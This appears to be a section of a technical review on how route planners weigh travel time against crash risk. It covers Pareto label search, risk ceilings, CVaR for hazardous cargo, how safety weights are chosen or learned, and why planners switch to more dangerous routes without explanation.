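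Deciding which main streets to use without exceeding the limit is a version of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Ahmadi, Raith and colleagues (2024) note in *Resource Constrained Pathfinding with Enhanced Bidirectional A∗ Search* that the route problem is NP-hard. This means that no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve every case quickly as the network grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

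Real road networks are usually easier than the worst case, because a planner can rule out many junctions before it starts searching. Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm calculates the lowest possible risk of getting from the start to each junction, and from that junction to the destination. If the two add up to more than the ceiling, no allowed route can use the junction. In their small worked example, the ceiling is 4 and two junctions each have lowest values of 3 and 2, which add up to 5, so the algorithm deletes both. It then searches from the start and the destination at the same time and joins the partial routes where they meet.

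The algorithm solved all 600 test problems, which came from three road maps, the largest with over 400,000 junctions. The slowest problem took about 21 minutes, and the average was between 2 and 77 seconds, depending on the map and the number of limits. An earlier algorithm failed to solve 27 of the 100 problems in the hardest group within an hour. Each problem had two or three limits, which were on travel time and features of the network, not on danger. A problem with a single risk limit would probably be quicker to solve. An average of 77 seconds is fine for planning a truck's route the night before, but too slow for a driver waiting at a junction.

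#### When no route qualifies

A risk ceiling of 1.5 rules out all three routes. A planner can detect this quickly by running Dijkstra's algorithm on risk alone, which gives a lowest possible risk of 2. It can then tell the reviewer that no route qualifies and that the safest one exceeds the ceiling by 0.5, which is more useful than a bare error message.

The designer has to decide in advance what the planner does when no route meets the risk limit. The planner could refuse to give a route, which may be the right choice for a truck still at its depot. But a truck already on the road needs a route, because stopping on the shoulder of a motorway is also dangerous. The planner could instead offer the safest route with a warning, or someone could raise the limit. If the software raises it without telling anyone, the reviewer may believe that the route meets the original limit.

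### Strict priority

With *strict priority*, the planner minimizes risk first and uses time only to break ties. In the example, it chooses C. The search is fast because Dijkstra's algorithm can apply the same rule when comparing junctions.

This method works poorly when a slightly safer route is much slower. Suppose the planner finds a route D that takes 90 minutes and has 1.99 serious crashes per million trips. It will choose D over C, adding 50 minutes per trip to avoid one serious crash in every 100 million trips. Over that many trips, the extra travel time comes to about 9,500 years. No road-safety estimate is precise enough to distinguish 1.99 from 2. Exact ties are also rare, so travel time hardly ever affects the choice.

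A tolerance helps with this. If the planner treats all risks within 0.5 of the lowest as equal, C and D tie on risk and C wins on time. But this is a risk limit set 0.5 above the risk of the safest available route. If D's risk were 1.4, the limit would be 1.9 and the planner would still take the 50-minute detour.

On a road network, a weighted sum with a large enough weight gives the same result as strict priority. With C and D, the weight has to be above 5,000 minutes per crash per million trips (50 divided by 0.01). This doesn't hold for vehicles that can move anywhere, such as a drone in open airspace. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) shows that no single combined score can reproduce strict priority in continuous domains. Roughly speaking, the drone can often reduce its risk slightly by flying slightly farther from a hazard. For any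 weight, some of these reductions may be too small to justify the longer flight, but strict priority would still choose them.

A designer might still want strict priority when the first objective is a count of serious violations, such as entering closed airspace. Several routes will often have no violations, and the planner can then choose the fastest of them. Strict priority works poorly with crash estimates calculated to several decimal places, because routes rarely tie and travel time rarely affects the choice.

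### Keeping every useful trade-off

The methods described so far require someone to choose a weight, a ceiling or an order of priority before the search. *Label-based search* finds all the Pareto-optimal trade-offs and leaves the choice until afterwards. Each *label* stores the time and risk of one way of reaching a junction, along with a link to the previous label so that the planner can trace the route back.

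The search begins with one label at the starting point, with 0 minutes and a risk of 0. The planner repeatedly takes a label and extends it along each outgoing link by adding the link's time and risk. It then compares the new label with those already at the far end of the link. If an existing label is at least as good on both numbers, the planner discards the new one. Otherwise, it keeps the new label and removes any existing label that is no better on either number. The search ends when no labels are left to extend.

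In the earlier example, a driver reaches the far end of the ring road in 12 minutes with a risk of 3. If a second route there takes 15 minutes with a risk of 1, the planner keeps both labels, (12, 3) and (15, 1), because the first route is faster and the second is safer. Suppose the planner then finds a third route with the label (16, 2). This route is safer than the ring road, but the second route is both faster and safer than the third, so the planner deletes the third label.

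Deleting the third way is safe because any road that can follow it can also follow the second. The city street after the junction adds 6 minutes and a risk of 1, so the two remaining labels become (18, 4) and (21, 2). The deleted label would have become (22, 3), which is still worse than (21, 2) in both time and risk.

This argument assumes that the street is the same whenever a traveller reaches it. If the street becomes much safer when the school run ends at 9:00, arriving a minute later could be an advantage, and the planner may have deleted the label for the later arrival. A planner that uses different risk figures for different times of day has to allow for this.

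At the destination, A, B and C all remain, so the list now includes B. The drawback is that the list can be long. *Approximate bi-criteria search by efficient representation of subsets of the Pareto-optimal frontier* (2020) notes that the number of Pareto-optimal routes can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Peer, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Evaluation Gap*, counted Pareto-optimal routes and timed the searches for them on New York's road network, which has 264,346 junctions. With distance and travel time as the objectives, the median trip had 94 Pareto-optimal routes and took 0.04 seconds to solve. With a third objective, the medians rose to 9,291 routes and 12 seconds. With five objectives, 40 of the 100 searches were unfinished after 24 hours.

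Distance and travel time are easy to optimize together because short roads tend to be quick. Their correlation in New York was 0.96. Danger and travel time are probably less closely correlated. Peer and colleagues' nearest equivalent is a set of video-game maps where a path should be short and avoid being seen by guards. These two objectives had almost no correlation, but the median trip still had only 90 Pareto-optimal paths. On one map, exposure differed by a factor of about 20 across the Pareto-optimal paths, while length differed by a factor of only about two. On the two-objective road maps, the paths differed by a factor of less than 1.4 on either objective. If crash risk behaves more like exposure to guards, a planner that keeps all the Pareto-optimal paths will sometimes find large safety gains for modest delays.

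#### How current algorithms save work

Much of the work in a label-based search is comparing labels, so newer algorithms try to discard them early. One way is to run Dijkstra's algorithm backward from the destination, once for time and once for risk. This gives the minimum time and the minimum risk of travelling from each junction to the destination. Suppose a label has a time of 18 minutes and a risk of 4, and finishing the trip adds at least 19 minutes and at least 2 to the risk. The complete route would then take at least 37 minutes and have a risk of at least 6. If the planner has already found route B, which takes 36 minutes and has a risk of 5.5, it can discard the label without exploring further.

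The order of the search also reduces the work of comparing labels. If the planner always takes the label with the lowest estimated total time, a later label at the same junction can't be faster than an earlier one, so the planner only has to compare their risks. BOA∗, an algorithm for two objectives, uses this to replace a search through a long list with a single comparison against the lowest risk so far at that junction.

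EMOA∗ and NWMOA∗ handle more objectives. In Peer and colleagues' tests, NWMOA∗ was twice as fast as a competing algorithm on the New York network with two objectives, and nearly 19 times as fast on an artificial grid. *Asynchronous Parallel Search for Exact Multi-Objective Shortest Paths with Versioned Frontier Snapshots* (2026) describes a newer approach that divides the search among parallel workers and still finds every Pareto-optimal combination.

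#### Cutting the list to a few options

One way to shorten a list of 94 routes is to drop a route if another is at most slightly worse on every objective. With a tolerance of 10%, all three example routes stay, because C takes 11% longer than B. With a tolerance of 12%, C is close enough to B on time and better on risk, so B drops out again.

Peer and colleagues found that a 10% tolerance cut the median list by about 90%, averaged over several kinds of map. Halle, Felner and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Preprocessing Framework for Efficient Approximate Bi-Objective Shortest-Path Computation* that a small tolerance can leave only one route when two objectives are closely related. A percentage tolerance also means very different things for time and risk. Ten percent of a 40-minute trip is 4 minutes, while ten percent of a risk of 2 serious crashes per million trips is one serious crash in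 5 million trips.

A designer can instead fix the number of options and ask for the routes that best represent the whole list. *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems* (2008) studies this problem. In the example, the best pair is A and C, because a driver who wanted B could take C and travel only 11% longer. If the options were A and B, a driver who wanted C would have to accept 2.75 times the risk.

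Some planners recommend a single route. *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (2026) describes a system that collects candidate routes and recommends the one with the highest score. Rollo and Po's *MODyPer* (2025), a planner for pedestrians and cyclists, offers several ways to choose a route. One lets users set limits on the objectives, and another looks for the "most balanced" route without user input.

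To find the balanced route, the planner puts the objectives on a common scale and chooses the route closest to the best value on all of them. With 0 as the best value on the list and 1 as the worst, A becomes (0, 1), B becomes (0.6, 0.58) and C becomes (1, 0). B is closest to (0, 0), at a distance of 0.84 compared with 1 for the others. The choice depends heavily on which other routes are on the list, so this method is less neutral than it looks.

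If we add the 90-minute route D, the time scale runs from 30 to 90 minutes instead of 30 to 40. C's 40 minutes now count as only 0.17, so the balanced choice changes from B to C, although B and C are the same as before and hardly anyone would take D. A designer could prevent this by fixing the scales in advance, but that means deciding how many minutes are worth a given amount of risk, which is the same decision as choosing a weight.

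Rollo and Po's planner is also slow. For trips of 500 metres to 3 km, it took about 40 seconds to generate 1,000 candidate paths and another minute to pick out the Pareto-optimal ones. A pedestrian could walk more than 100 metres in that time, though Rollo and Po describe the planner as efficient enough for real-world use.

### Planning for rare disasters

The example so far treats every serious crash as equally bad. When severity varies, two routes can have the same expected harm but very different worst cases. Suppose a truck carrying a toxic gas has two roads to choose from.

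| | Country road | City road |
|---|---|---|
| Gas releases per million trips | 20 | 1 |
| People harmed in each release | 10 | 200 |
| Expected number of people harmed per million trips | 200 | 200 |
| Average number harmed in the worst 10 of a million trips | 10 | 20 |

A planner that minimizes expected harm has no reason to prefer either road. One alternative is to limit the probability of failure, where failure here means any release of gas:

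probability of a release on the route ≤ δ

If δ is 5 in a million, the country road exceeds the limit and the city road does not. The limit doesn't depend on how many people a release would harm, so the planner would send the truck through the city even if a release there harmed 20,000 people. If a designer defined failure as harm to more than 50 people, the country road would have a failure probability of zero and the city road 1 in a million, so the ranking would reverse.

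The other measure is *conditional value at risk*, the average harm in the worst share of outcomes, where the designer chooses the share. If it is the worst 10 trips in a million, each of the ten on the country road is a release that harms 10 people, so the average is 10. On the city road, one trip harms 200 people and the other nine harm nobody, so the average is 20. By this measure the country road is better, the opposite of the result from the original probability limit.

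For a harm L and a worst share q, the general formula is:

CVaR = the minimum over z of [z + E(max(L − z, 0)) ÷ q]

E means the expected value, and the best z is the level of harm at which the worst share begins. For the country road, the best z is 10. No trip is worse than that, so the second term is zero and the result is 10. For the city road, the best z is 0, and the expected harm of 0.0002 people per trip is divided by 0.00001 to give 20.

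To give extra weight to disasters on the road, the share has to be smaller than the probability of an accident, which is often a few in a million. A planner that looked at the worst 5% of trips would average over 50,000 trips in every million. That group includes every release on either road, and the rest of its trips are harmless, so both roads would score 0.004 and the measure would rank routes exactly as expected harm does.

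The two measures also differ in how easily a planner can use them on a network. If releases on different links are independent, the planner can handle a limit on the probability of failure with the same algorithms as any other risk limit. It assigns each link the negative logarithm of its probability of being safe, as in the calculation described earlier, and caps the route's total at −ln(1 − δ).

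A route's conditional value at risk can't be found by adding up the values for its links. Suppose the country road consists of two links, each with 10 releases per million trips, and each release harms 10 people. For each link, the average harm over the worst 10 trips in a million is 10 people. The average for the whole road is also 10, not 20, because the releases happen on different trips and the worst 10 trips still harm 10 people each. A planner that added up the links' values would rate the country road as badly as the city road.

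One solution is to treat each possible situation as a separate objective. A route might have one score in dry weather, another in fog and a third on ice. *Search for Choquet-optimal paths under uncertainty* (2012) applies label-based search to such problems, using a different measure of risk. The planner can delete a partial route if another is at least as good in every situation, because the measure never improves when a score gets worse. Conditional value at risk has the same property, so the planner can find the remaining routes and then calculate the measure for each one. But every situation adds another number to each label, and Peer and colleagues' searches often failed to finish with only five.

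Disaster rates are the hardest to estimate accurately. The estimate of one release per million trips on the city road might be based on a single recorded accident. If the true rate is two per million, both the expected harm and the conditional value at risk double, and the country road is better by both measures.

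## Where the weight on safety comes from

A planner's weight on risk puts a price on a crash, even if the person who set it never thought about money.

### The price of avoiding a crash

In the three-route example, a weight of 2 means that the planner chooses a route up to 2 minutes longer if it has one fewer serious crash per million trips. Over a million trips, that is up to 2 million minutes, or about 33,000 hours, of extra travel for each crash avoided.

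Converting hours into money requires a value of time. *An Extensible and Personalizable Multi-Modal Trip Planner* (Liu, Fritz and Klenk, 2019) uses $20 and $30 an hour in its examples. A weight of 2 values a serious crash at about $667,000 if time is worth $20 an hour, and at $1 million if it is worth $30. The Ohio study described earlier used US federal estimates of $655,000 for a crash with a serious injury and about $11.3 million for a fatal one. At $20 an hour, a weight of 2 is therefore about right for a serious injury but about a seventeenth of what a fatal crash would justify. If one serious crash in 20 is fatal, the average cost is about $1.2 million and the weight should be about 3.6. The federal estimates are in 2016 dollars, so current ones would be higher.

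The value placed on time affects the route as much as the value placed on a crash. If a serious crash is priced at $655,000 and time at $20 an hour, the weight on safety is 1.97 and the planner chooses route C. If time is priced at $30 an hour, the weight falls to 1.31 and the planner chooses route A, which has four times as many crashes as C. The planner switches routes at about $23.60 an hour.

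A risk limit also implies a trade-off between time and safety, but the trade-off varies from trip to trip. Lowering the limit from 8 to 7.9 moves the planner from A to B, which adds 40,000 hours for each crash avoided. Lowering it from 5.5 to 5.4 moves the planner from B to C, which adds about 19,000. A company that uses the same limit everywhere is making very different trade-offs on different trips, probably without knowing it.

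### Settings chosen by engineers and companies

Engineers often set the weight by hand. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a formula that takes the travel time and adds manually tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. If the penalty for an unpaved road is 2 minutes, the planner uses the road only when it saves more than 2 minutes. That penalty might cover danger, discomfort or damage to the car, and nobody can tell from the total how much of it is for danger. The researchers who set out to improve the formula couldn't see all the features it used.

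Engineers can also guess what different drivers want. *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025) describes a planner whose developers invented three users. Teemu, 22, has a new sports car and wants to avoid road salt. Tapio, 45, wants the shortest and fastest route. Tuire, 72, visits her grandchildren. The developers judged how much each would care about distance, traffic, weather and road works, then scaled the weights to add up to 1. These weights alone don't show how much of one factor the planner will trade for another, because a weight of 0.5 on distance has a different effect in kilometres than in miles unless the developers also put the factors on a common scale.

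Airlines set the weight of time against fuel as company policy, using a number called the *cost index*. This is the cost of a minute of flying time divided by the cost of a kilogram of fuel, although some aircraft use other units. If a minute costs $40 and a kilogram of fuel costs $0.80, the index is 50, and the aircraft will burn up to 50 extra kilograms of fuel to save a minute. The index mainly determines speed, but flight-planning software can apply the same costs to the route. The index has no term for danger. Airlines handle safety mostly through limits, such as minimum fuel reserves and closed airspace, that a flight must meet whatever its index. An airline can therefore raise the index when fuel gets cheaper without loosening those limits.

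### Asking the traveler

Users of Liu and colleagues' planner, which covers walking, cycling, driving, taxis and public transport, set the prices themselves. They state how many dollars they would pay to save an hour and to avoid one unit of something undesirable, such as crime. They also state how many hours of driving are as bad as an hour of each other mode. One invented user, Alice, would pay $20 to save an hour, and rates an hour of walking as bad as 3 hours of driving and an hour of public transport as bad as 0.25. An hour on foot therefore adds $60 to a route's cost, and an hour on a train adds $5 plus the fare.

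Another invented user, Bob, would pay 25 cents to avoid one crime. At $20 an hour, that is worth a 45-second detour. But the planner counts recorded crimes near Bob's route, giving closer ones more weight, rather than estimating his chance of being robbed. If passing one recorded crime raises his chance of becoming a victim by 1 in a million, his 25 cents implies a price of $250,000 per crime against him. If it raises the chance by 1 in 10 million, the price is $2.5 million. Bob can't be expected to know which figure is right. He also rules out any neighborhood with more than fifteen crimes in the past month, and that limit may reflect his wishes better than the 25 cents does.

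Drivers would have the same difficulty with crashes. If their time is worth $20 an hour, a weight of 2 means paying 67 cents to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a serious crash, and few people could say whether that is too much.

A person may also weigh safety differently on different trips. In interviews for *When Shortest Isn't Safest* (2026), some older pedestrians liked streets without cars because they were relaxing, while others feared falling on an empty street where nobody would find them. The study concludes that acceptance of a route depends on context rather than fixed preferences. If so, a weight that a person chose for a daytime walk could be wrong for the same walk after dark.

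### Learning the weight from past trips

*Inverse reinforcement learning* avoids these questions by working backward from the routes people took. An ordinary planner starts with the cost of each link and finds a route. Here, the algorithm starts with the routes and looks for costs that would explain them. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review such methods. A standard version assumes that drivers usually prefer cheaper routes, but not always:

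probability of a route = exp(−cost ÷ μ) ÷ the sum of exp(−cost ÷ μ) over all routes

The number μ says how random the choices are. When it is large, drivers pay little attention to differences in cost.

Suppose route B is closed, μ is 5 minutes, and 60% of drivers took A while 40% took C. The algorithm might start with a weight of zero on risk, so that only travel time affects the predicted choices. A takes 30 minutes and C takes 40, so the formula predicts that 88% of drivers will take A. That split would give an average risk of 7.3 crashes per million trips, but the real drivers' average was 5.6. Because the real drivers took less risk than predicted, the algorithm raises the weight and predicts again. It stops at a weight of about 1.33, where the formula gives the observed 60%.

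With that weight, A scores 40.6 and C scores 42.7. A planner that recommends only the lowest-scoring route will therefore send everyone along A, although 40% of the drivers chose C. The weight also depends on μ, and the same trips give a weight of about 0.99 when μ is 10. A single pair of routes isn't enough to separate the weight from μ, but trips between many different places can help.

#### Google's experiment

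Google applied this approach to a worldwide road network with hundreds of millions of links. Its researchers divided the network into regions and trained a model for each, using about 110 million trips in total. To save computing time, the algorithm considered many alternatives close to the route a driver took, then assumed the route with the lowest total penalty for the rest of the trip. The features included predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, surface and type of road. The largest model could also adjust the penalty for each link separately. Google can store the final penalties and answer requests with an ordinary shortest-path search.

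The researchers then tested how well different costs predicted later car trips.

| Costs used | Trips matched exactly | Average overlap with the real route |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Travel time plus manual penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Learned costs | 49.6% | 72.1% |

Google describes the gain over the manual penalties as 15.9%, a relative figure equal to just under 7 percentage points, and the overlap improved by only 3 points. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) also reports a "global" gain of 24.1% for two-wheelers, but the research paper had no global data for them, and its two-wheeler tests covered a smaller group of cities.

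Barnes describes a road in Nottingham that Google Maps treated as private because it had a large gate, which meant drivers were sent on a longer detour. Drivers kept using the road because the gate was almost never closed, and the model learned from their trips to send others that way.

None of this shows how much drivers value safety. The research paper lists safety among the things drivers trade off, but it doesn't name crash records among the model's inputs. All the trips also came from people using Google's navigation, many of whom were probably following a route Google had suggested. The algorithm would treat that route as the driver's own preference.

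Google does not appear to have published a successor. Other researchers have tried more flexible models that predict routes from longer sequences of roads. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) notes that most of these methods still don't try to recover the cost a driver perceives on each link.

#### Drivers who don't know the danger

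A driver who takes a dangerous road may not know that it is dangerous. Suppose drivers would accept 5 extra minutes to avoid one crash per million trips, but believe that A has 3 crashes per million trips when it really has 8. With risk converted to minutes, they would put A at 45 (30 + 5 × 3) and C at 50 (40 + 5 × 2), so they take A. An analyst who assumes that the drivers know the true risks will conclude that their weight on safety is below 1.67. A planner with that weight would keep sending them along A, even though they would choose C if they knew A's true risk.

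The evidence suggests that such mistakes are common. In 1980, researchers asked 60 drivers to rate the risk along a 16-mile rural route, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.37 with the objective risk. Beca's *Actual and Perceived Risk and Effects on Driver Behaviour Report* (2014) found that New Zealand drivers considered curves riskier than straighter roads with hazards such as power poles, even when the curves had barriers. A planner that learned from these drivers might avoid curves with barriers and ignore the poles. Ito, Terra and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived traffic safety's impact on cycling route choice with street-level images*, measured how much extra travel time cyclists would accept for a route that looks safer. This helps predict where cyclists will go, but it doesn't measure how much extra time they would accept for a lower risk of crashing.

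Drivers also avoid roads for reasons unrelated to danger. In *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (2019), one driver skipped a suggested shortcut because it was narrow and bad in the dark. Another left the suggested route because it was almost twice as long as his usual one. Tran and colleagues list six possible explanations for why a driver appears to avoid a toll road, including a school deadline, incomplete information and a gap in the GPS record. They warn that an unrestricted model can mistake any of them for a preference.

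A better test is to tell drivers the risks and see whether they change routes. In an experiment with food-delivery riders in Amsterdam and Copenhagen, crash information encouraged riders to choose safer routes, even when those routes were longer. The choices were hypothetical, and a rider with a late order might behave differently. But if information alone changes a rider's choice, the earlier choice didn't reliably show what the rider wanted.

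### Plain-language requests

Language models let travelers describe what they want in words, but the software still has to turn those words into numbers. *Constraint-Aware Route Recommendation from Natural Language via Hierarchical LLM Agents* (Zhe, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several language-model agents share this work. One agent reads the request and gives each feature, such as scenery or safety, a value of 0 if the user didn't mention it, 0.5 for a moderate preference or 1 for a strong requirement. Another agent uses these values to choose the objectives and weights for a conventional search, and a final agent checks and describes the result.

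Safety therefore gets no weight when a user doesn't mention it. If the user states no preferences, the system looks for the shortest route. Treating silence about safety as indifference is strange, since someone who asks for a scenic drive presumably still wants a safe one.

Zhe and colleagues tested the agent that reads requests on 100 examples written by GPT-4o, which also ran the system. The agent scored a perfect 1 for extracting firm constraints but 0.79 for preferences. They then varied one request on an artificial map and recorded the cost of each resulting route.

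| Request | Danger | Distance | Tolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.54 | 35.46 | 1.70 |
| More scenic | 7.86 | 36.38 | 7.25 |
| Safer | 7.54 | 35.46 | 1.70 |
| Shortest | 7.41 | 32.97 | 2.60 |

When asked for a safer route, the system returned the original one. Zhe and colleagues conclude that the original was already the safest, but in their own results the shortest route was less dangerous. The system may have kept the original route because its tolls were lower. The difference in danger is under 2% and comes from one artificial map, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures occur. Newer models may also interpret requests better than GPT-4o, but they still couldn't work out from a three-level scale how many minutes a crash is worth.

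*OPENPATH* (2026) describes a more cautious system, which tells the user when no route meets a firm requirement. But the system starts from the three fastest options in Google Maps, adds some cycling variants and reorders the list to suit the user. If the safest route is the tenth fastest, the system may never consider it.

A planner can understand a request perfectly and still leave out routes that the traveler would like. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied this problem in travel and shopping plans in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026). Someone might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8, but happily accept 3.3 if meals cost less than $30. A planner that treats 3.8 as a firm limit will never find those restaurants.

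Zhang and colleagues built 88 travel requests, each with one such hidden trade-off, and a simulated user who accepted or rejected the plans. Given the original request, a planner produced an acceptable plan 12% of the time. Adding the missing trade-off raised this to 55%, while ignoring the user's stated preferences lowered it to 8%. In a comparison using the same model, asking the user questions before planning led to an acceptable plan 22% of the time, compared with 35% for showing plans outside the original request one at a time.

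The requests were designed to contain a worthwhile trade-off, so the gain would probably be smaller for ordinary ones. The simulated user also had fixed preferences, although its choices matched the majority of 20 human participants in 11 of 12 scenarios, with a tie in the other. Zhang and colleagues didn't test road routes, but the method would be easy to apply to them. A driver who asks for a trip of at most 35 minutes has ruled out B and C. The driver might accept C if shown that it would cut the risk by three quarters and take 10 minutes longer than A, unless there is a flight to catch.

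### Whose risk counts

The weights described so far come from people who build, sell or use the planner. People who live on a street that receives diverted traffic don't request routes, and their wishes don't appear in the trip data. The Nottingham trips showed that drivers liked the road with the gate, but not whether its residents welcomed the traffic or how relieved people were on the narrow street that had been the detour.

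Counting people outside the vehicle can change which route is chosen. Suppose the risks in the three-route example cover only the vehicle's occupants, and each million trips also causes 0.5 serious crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists on A, 1 on B and 3 on C, which passes a school. With a weight of 2, C wins with a score of 44 if only occupants are counted. If everyone is counted, A wins with 47, compared with 49 for B and 50 for C. Choosing C, the safest route for the occupants, would have shifted danger to people outside the vehicle, including children near the school.

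One view is that the planner should serve the traveler, since public roads are open to everyone and a city that wants less traffic on a street can narrow it, add speed bumps or close it to through traffic. Drivers might also abandon an app that made their own trips more dangerous to protect strangers. But an app can fill a street with cars in an afternoon, and the city may need years to rebuild it. Residents also bear the added risk without getting any of the time saved.

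Another view is that an injury counts the same whoever suffers it. The usual formula for hazardous cargo already works this way, since it counts the people living near the road. Minimizing total harm can still put all the danger on a few people. In the earlier example of a city link and a country link, 1,000 truck trips a year would harm an expected 2 people on the country road or 10 in the city. But each of the country road's 500 residents would face a 0.4% chance of harm every year, compared with 0.1% for each city resident if the trucks went there.

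Limiting the risk to any one street is a reasonable compromise for people who may want to share the trips more fairly, because it prevents the worst concentrations of risk without requiring equal risk everywhere. Giving every resident the same 0.08% risk would mean sending 800 trucks through the city and 200 along the country road. This would cause a very large increase in harm, raising the expected number of people harmed from 2 to 8.4.

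There is also a problem with letting travelers choose a single weight for everyone's safety. If the weight depends on what their time is worth, a wealthier passenger can justify a faster route that is more dangerous to the same pedestrians. A planner could avoid this by using two weights:

score = time + w₁ × risk to occupants + w₂ × risk to others

The traveler could choose w₁, and a public authority could set w₂ for everyone. This seems fairer than using a single weight, though a parent or a bus company would still choose w₁ for passengers who had no say.

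It would also require separate risk estimates for people inside and outside the vehicle, and an estimate of how the risk to people outside changes when the planner sends more cars. Google's congestion experiment, described earlier, could have provided some evidence on this if it had reported crashes on the streets that received the extra traffic.

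## Why a planner switches to a more hazardous route without giving a reason

With a weight of 2, a planner picks C from the three example routes because it has the lowest score, 44, compared with 46 for A and 47 for B. Suppose a broken-down van adds 3 minutes to C just before the trip begins. C's score rises to 47, so the planner switches to A. This small delay therefore raises the car's risk from 2 to 8 serious crashes per million trips.

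### Tipping points

A *tipping point* is the value of an input at which two routes tie. If d is the delay on C in minutes, the planner prefers A when:

40 + d + (2 × 2) > 30 + (2 × 8)

This simplifies to 44 + d > 46, so the planner switches routes when the delay exceeds 2 minutes. At 1 minute and 59 seconds the car stays on C, and at 2 minutes and 1 second it takes a route with four times the risk.

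A gradual increase in delay can cause a sudden jump in risk because the car must take either C or A, and A's risk is 8 whether it beats C by a second or an hour. At the point where the planner switches, both routes score 46. C's score is 42 minutes of travel plus 4 for risk, while A's is 30 minutes plus 16 for risk. The planner compares only the totals, so its calculation doesn't flag the switch as a big change.

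A different weight moves the tipping point and can also change which route replaces C.

| Weight | Delay at which the planner leaves C | New route | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 12 seconds | A | 8 |
| 2 | 2 minutes | A | 8 |
| 3 | 6.5 minutes | B | 5.5 |

With a weight of 1.7, one red light could be enough to make the planner switch routes. With a weight of 3, the planner switches to B, which is less dangerous than A, only when the delay is much longer.

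Travel-time estimates are often too rough to keep a planner on one side of such a threshold. An error of 5% on a 40-minute trip is 2 minutes, which equals the gap between C and A at a weight of 2. If the estimated delay varies between 1 and 3 minutes, the planner will keep switching routes even if the real traffic is steady.

A small change in a risk estimate can also switch the route. At a weight of 2, the planner chooses A once C's risk rises above 3. A report of debris that raises C's risk from 2 to 3.5 will therefore send the car along A, where the risk is 8, even though the driver would be safer on C.

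The planner is following its weight here, even though the switch looks absurd. Taking A saves 10 minutes and adds 4.5 crashes per million trips, which a weight of 2 counts as 9 minutes, so the planner takes A. Anyone who objects to that switch is objecting to the weight. Switches are much harder to defend when they happen because an input is wrong, or because somebody changed a setting without considering what it would do to this trip.

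### Causes of a hazardous switch

#### Stale or missing hazard data

Suppose 1.5 of A's risk of 8 comes from roadworks. If the data feed that reports roadworks fails, the planner records a risk of 6.5 for A. A's score falls to 43, below C's 44, so the planner chooses A. The driver takes A and still meets the roadworks.

An outdated warning can cause the same switch. If a crew finished work on C last week but nobody removed the warning, the planner may still add 1.5 to C's risk. C then scores 47 and loses to A, although C is as safe as it was before the work.

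The error is far larger when software stores missing risk data as zero. A would then score 30 and win by 14 points, so no reasonable adjustment to the weight would correct it. Closed and flooded roads can also look fast, because a planner that estimates speeds from drivers' phones gets no readings from an empty road and may use the road's usual speed instead.

#### A changed weight or map

Lowering the weight from 2 to 1.6 gives A a score of 42.8 and C a score of 43.2, so the planner chooses A. An engineer might make that change to stop complaints about long detours in another city, without ever looking at this trip.

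A mistake with units would be worse. If an update starts measuring travel time in seconds but leaves the weight at 2, the planner will add at most 2 seconds to a trip to avoid one serious crash per million trips. It will still appear to consider safety but will almost always choose the fastest route.

Map updates can have the same effect without changing any safety setting. If an update raises the assumed speeds on A and cuts its travel time from 30 minutes to 27, A scores 43 and beats C.

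Records of software versions can help to trace such faults. The robotaxi company Waymo recalled software that could drive past stopped school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, limits the recall to versions released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. On 22 September, one car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm. This was a fault in driving, not in route choice, but an investigator could use release dates in the same way to find an update that changed a planner's routes.

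#### A relaxed risk limit

Now suppose the planner uses a risk ceiling of 5 instead of a weight. It chooses C, the only route that qualifies. Then a fallen tree closes C, and both remaining routes exceed the ceiling.

The route the planner then chooses depends on how the software relaxes the limit. If the software doubles the limit to 10, both A and B qualify, and the planner takes A because it is faster. If the software raises the limit only as far as necessary, to 5.5, the planner takes B. Doubling the limit therefore saves 6 minutes but adds 2.5 serious crashes per million trips, without anyone having decided to make that trade.

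The higher ceiling may also remain after the emergency ends. Once a crew removes the tree, C meets the original limit again, but a planner with a ceiling of 10 will keep choosing A until somebody resets the ceiling.

#### Congestion from rerouting

A planner that guides many vehicles can create the delay it reacts to. Suppose it guides 600 cars an hour, and every 200 cars an hour on a route add 1 minute to that route's travel time. With a weight of 2, the planner first sends all 600 along C. They add 3 minutes, which raises C's score to 47, so the planner sends the next hour's cars along A. A then scores 49 and the empty C is back at 44, so the planner switches back to C.

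If this continues, half the cars take A and half take C, and the average risk is 5. A planner that predicted the congestion would send 500 cars an hour along C and 100 along A. Both routes would then score 46.5, so nobody would gain by switching, and the average risk would be 3. The planner sends the 200 extra cars an hour along A only because it doesn't account for how its own routing affects traffic.

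The example keeps risk fixed as traffic grows. Real crash risk probably changes with congestion, but the research reviewed earlier doesn't agree on how.

### What the arrival time hides

A driver whose app shows only the new travel time sees the same thing in all these cases.

| Cause of the switch from C to A | What changed in the planner | Score of A | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real delay | C's time rises to 43 minutes | 46 | 47 |
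| Lost hazard report | A's recorded risk falls to 6.5 | 43 | 44 |
| Old warning | C's recorded risk rises to 3.5 | 46 | 47 |
| Lower weight | The weight falls to 1.6 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Relaxed limit | The risk ceiling rises from 5 to 10 after C closes | not used | not used |

Each time, the display changes from 40 minutes to 30. The driver can't tell whether there is a real traffic jam or a failed data feed, and has little reason to question the change because arriving earlier seems good.

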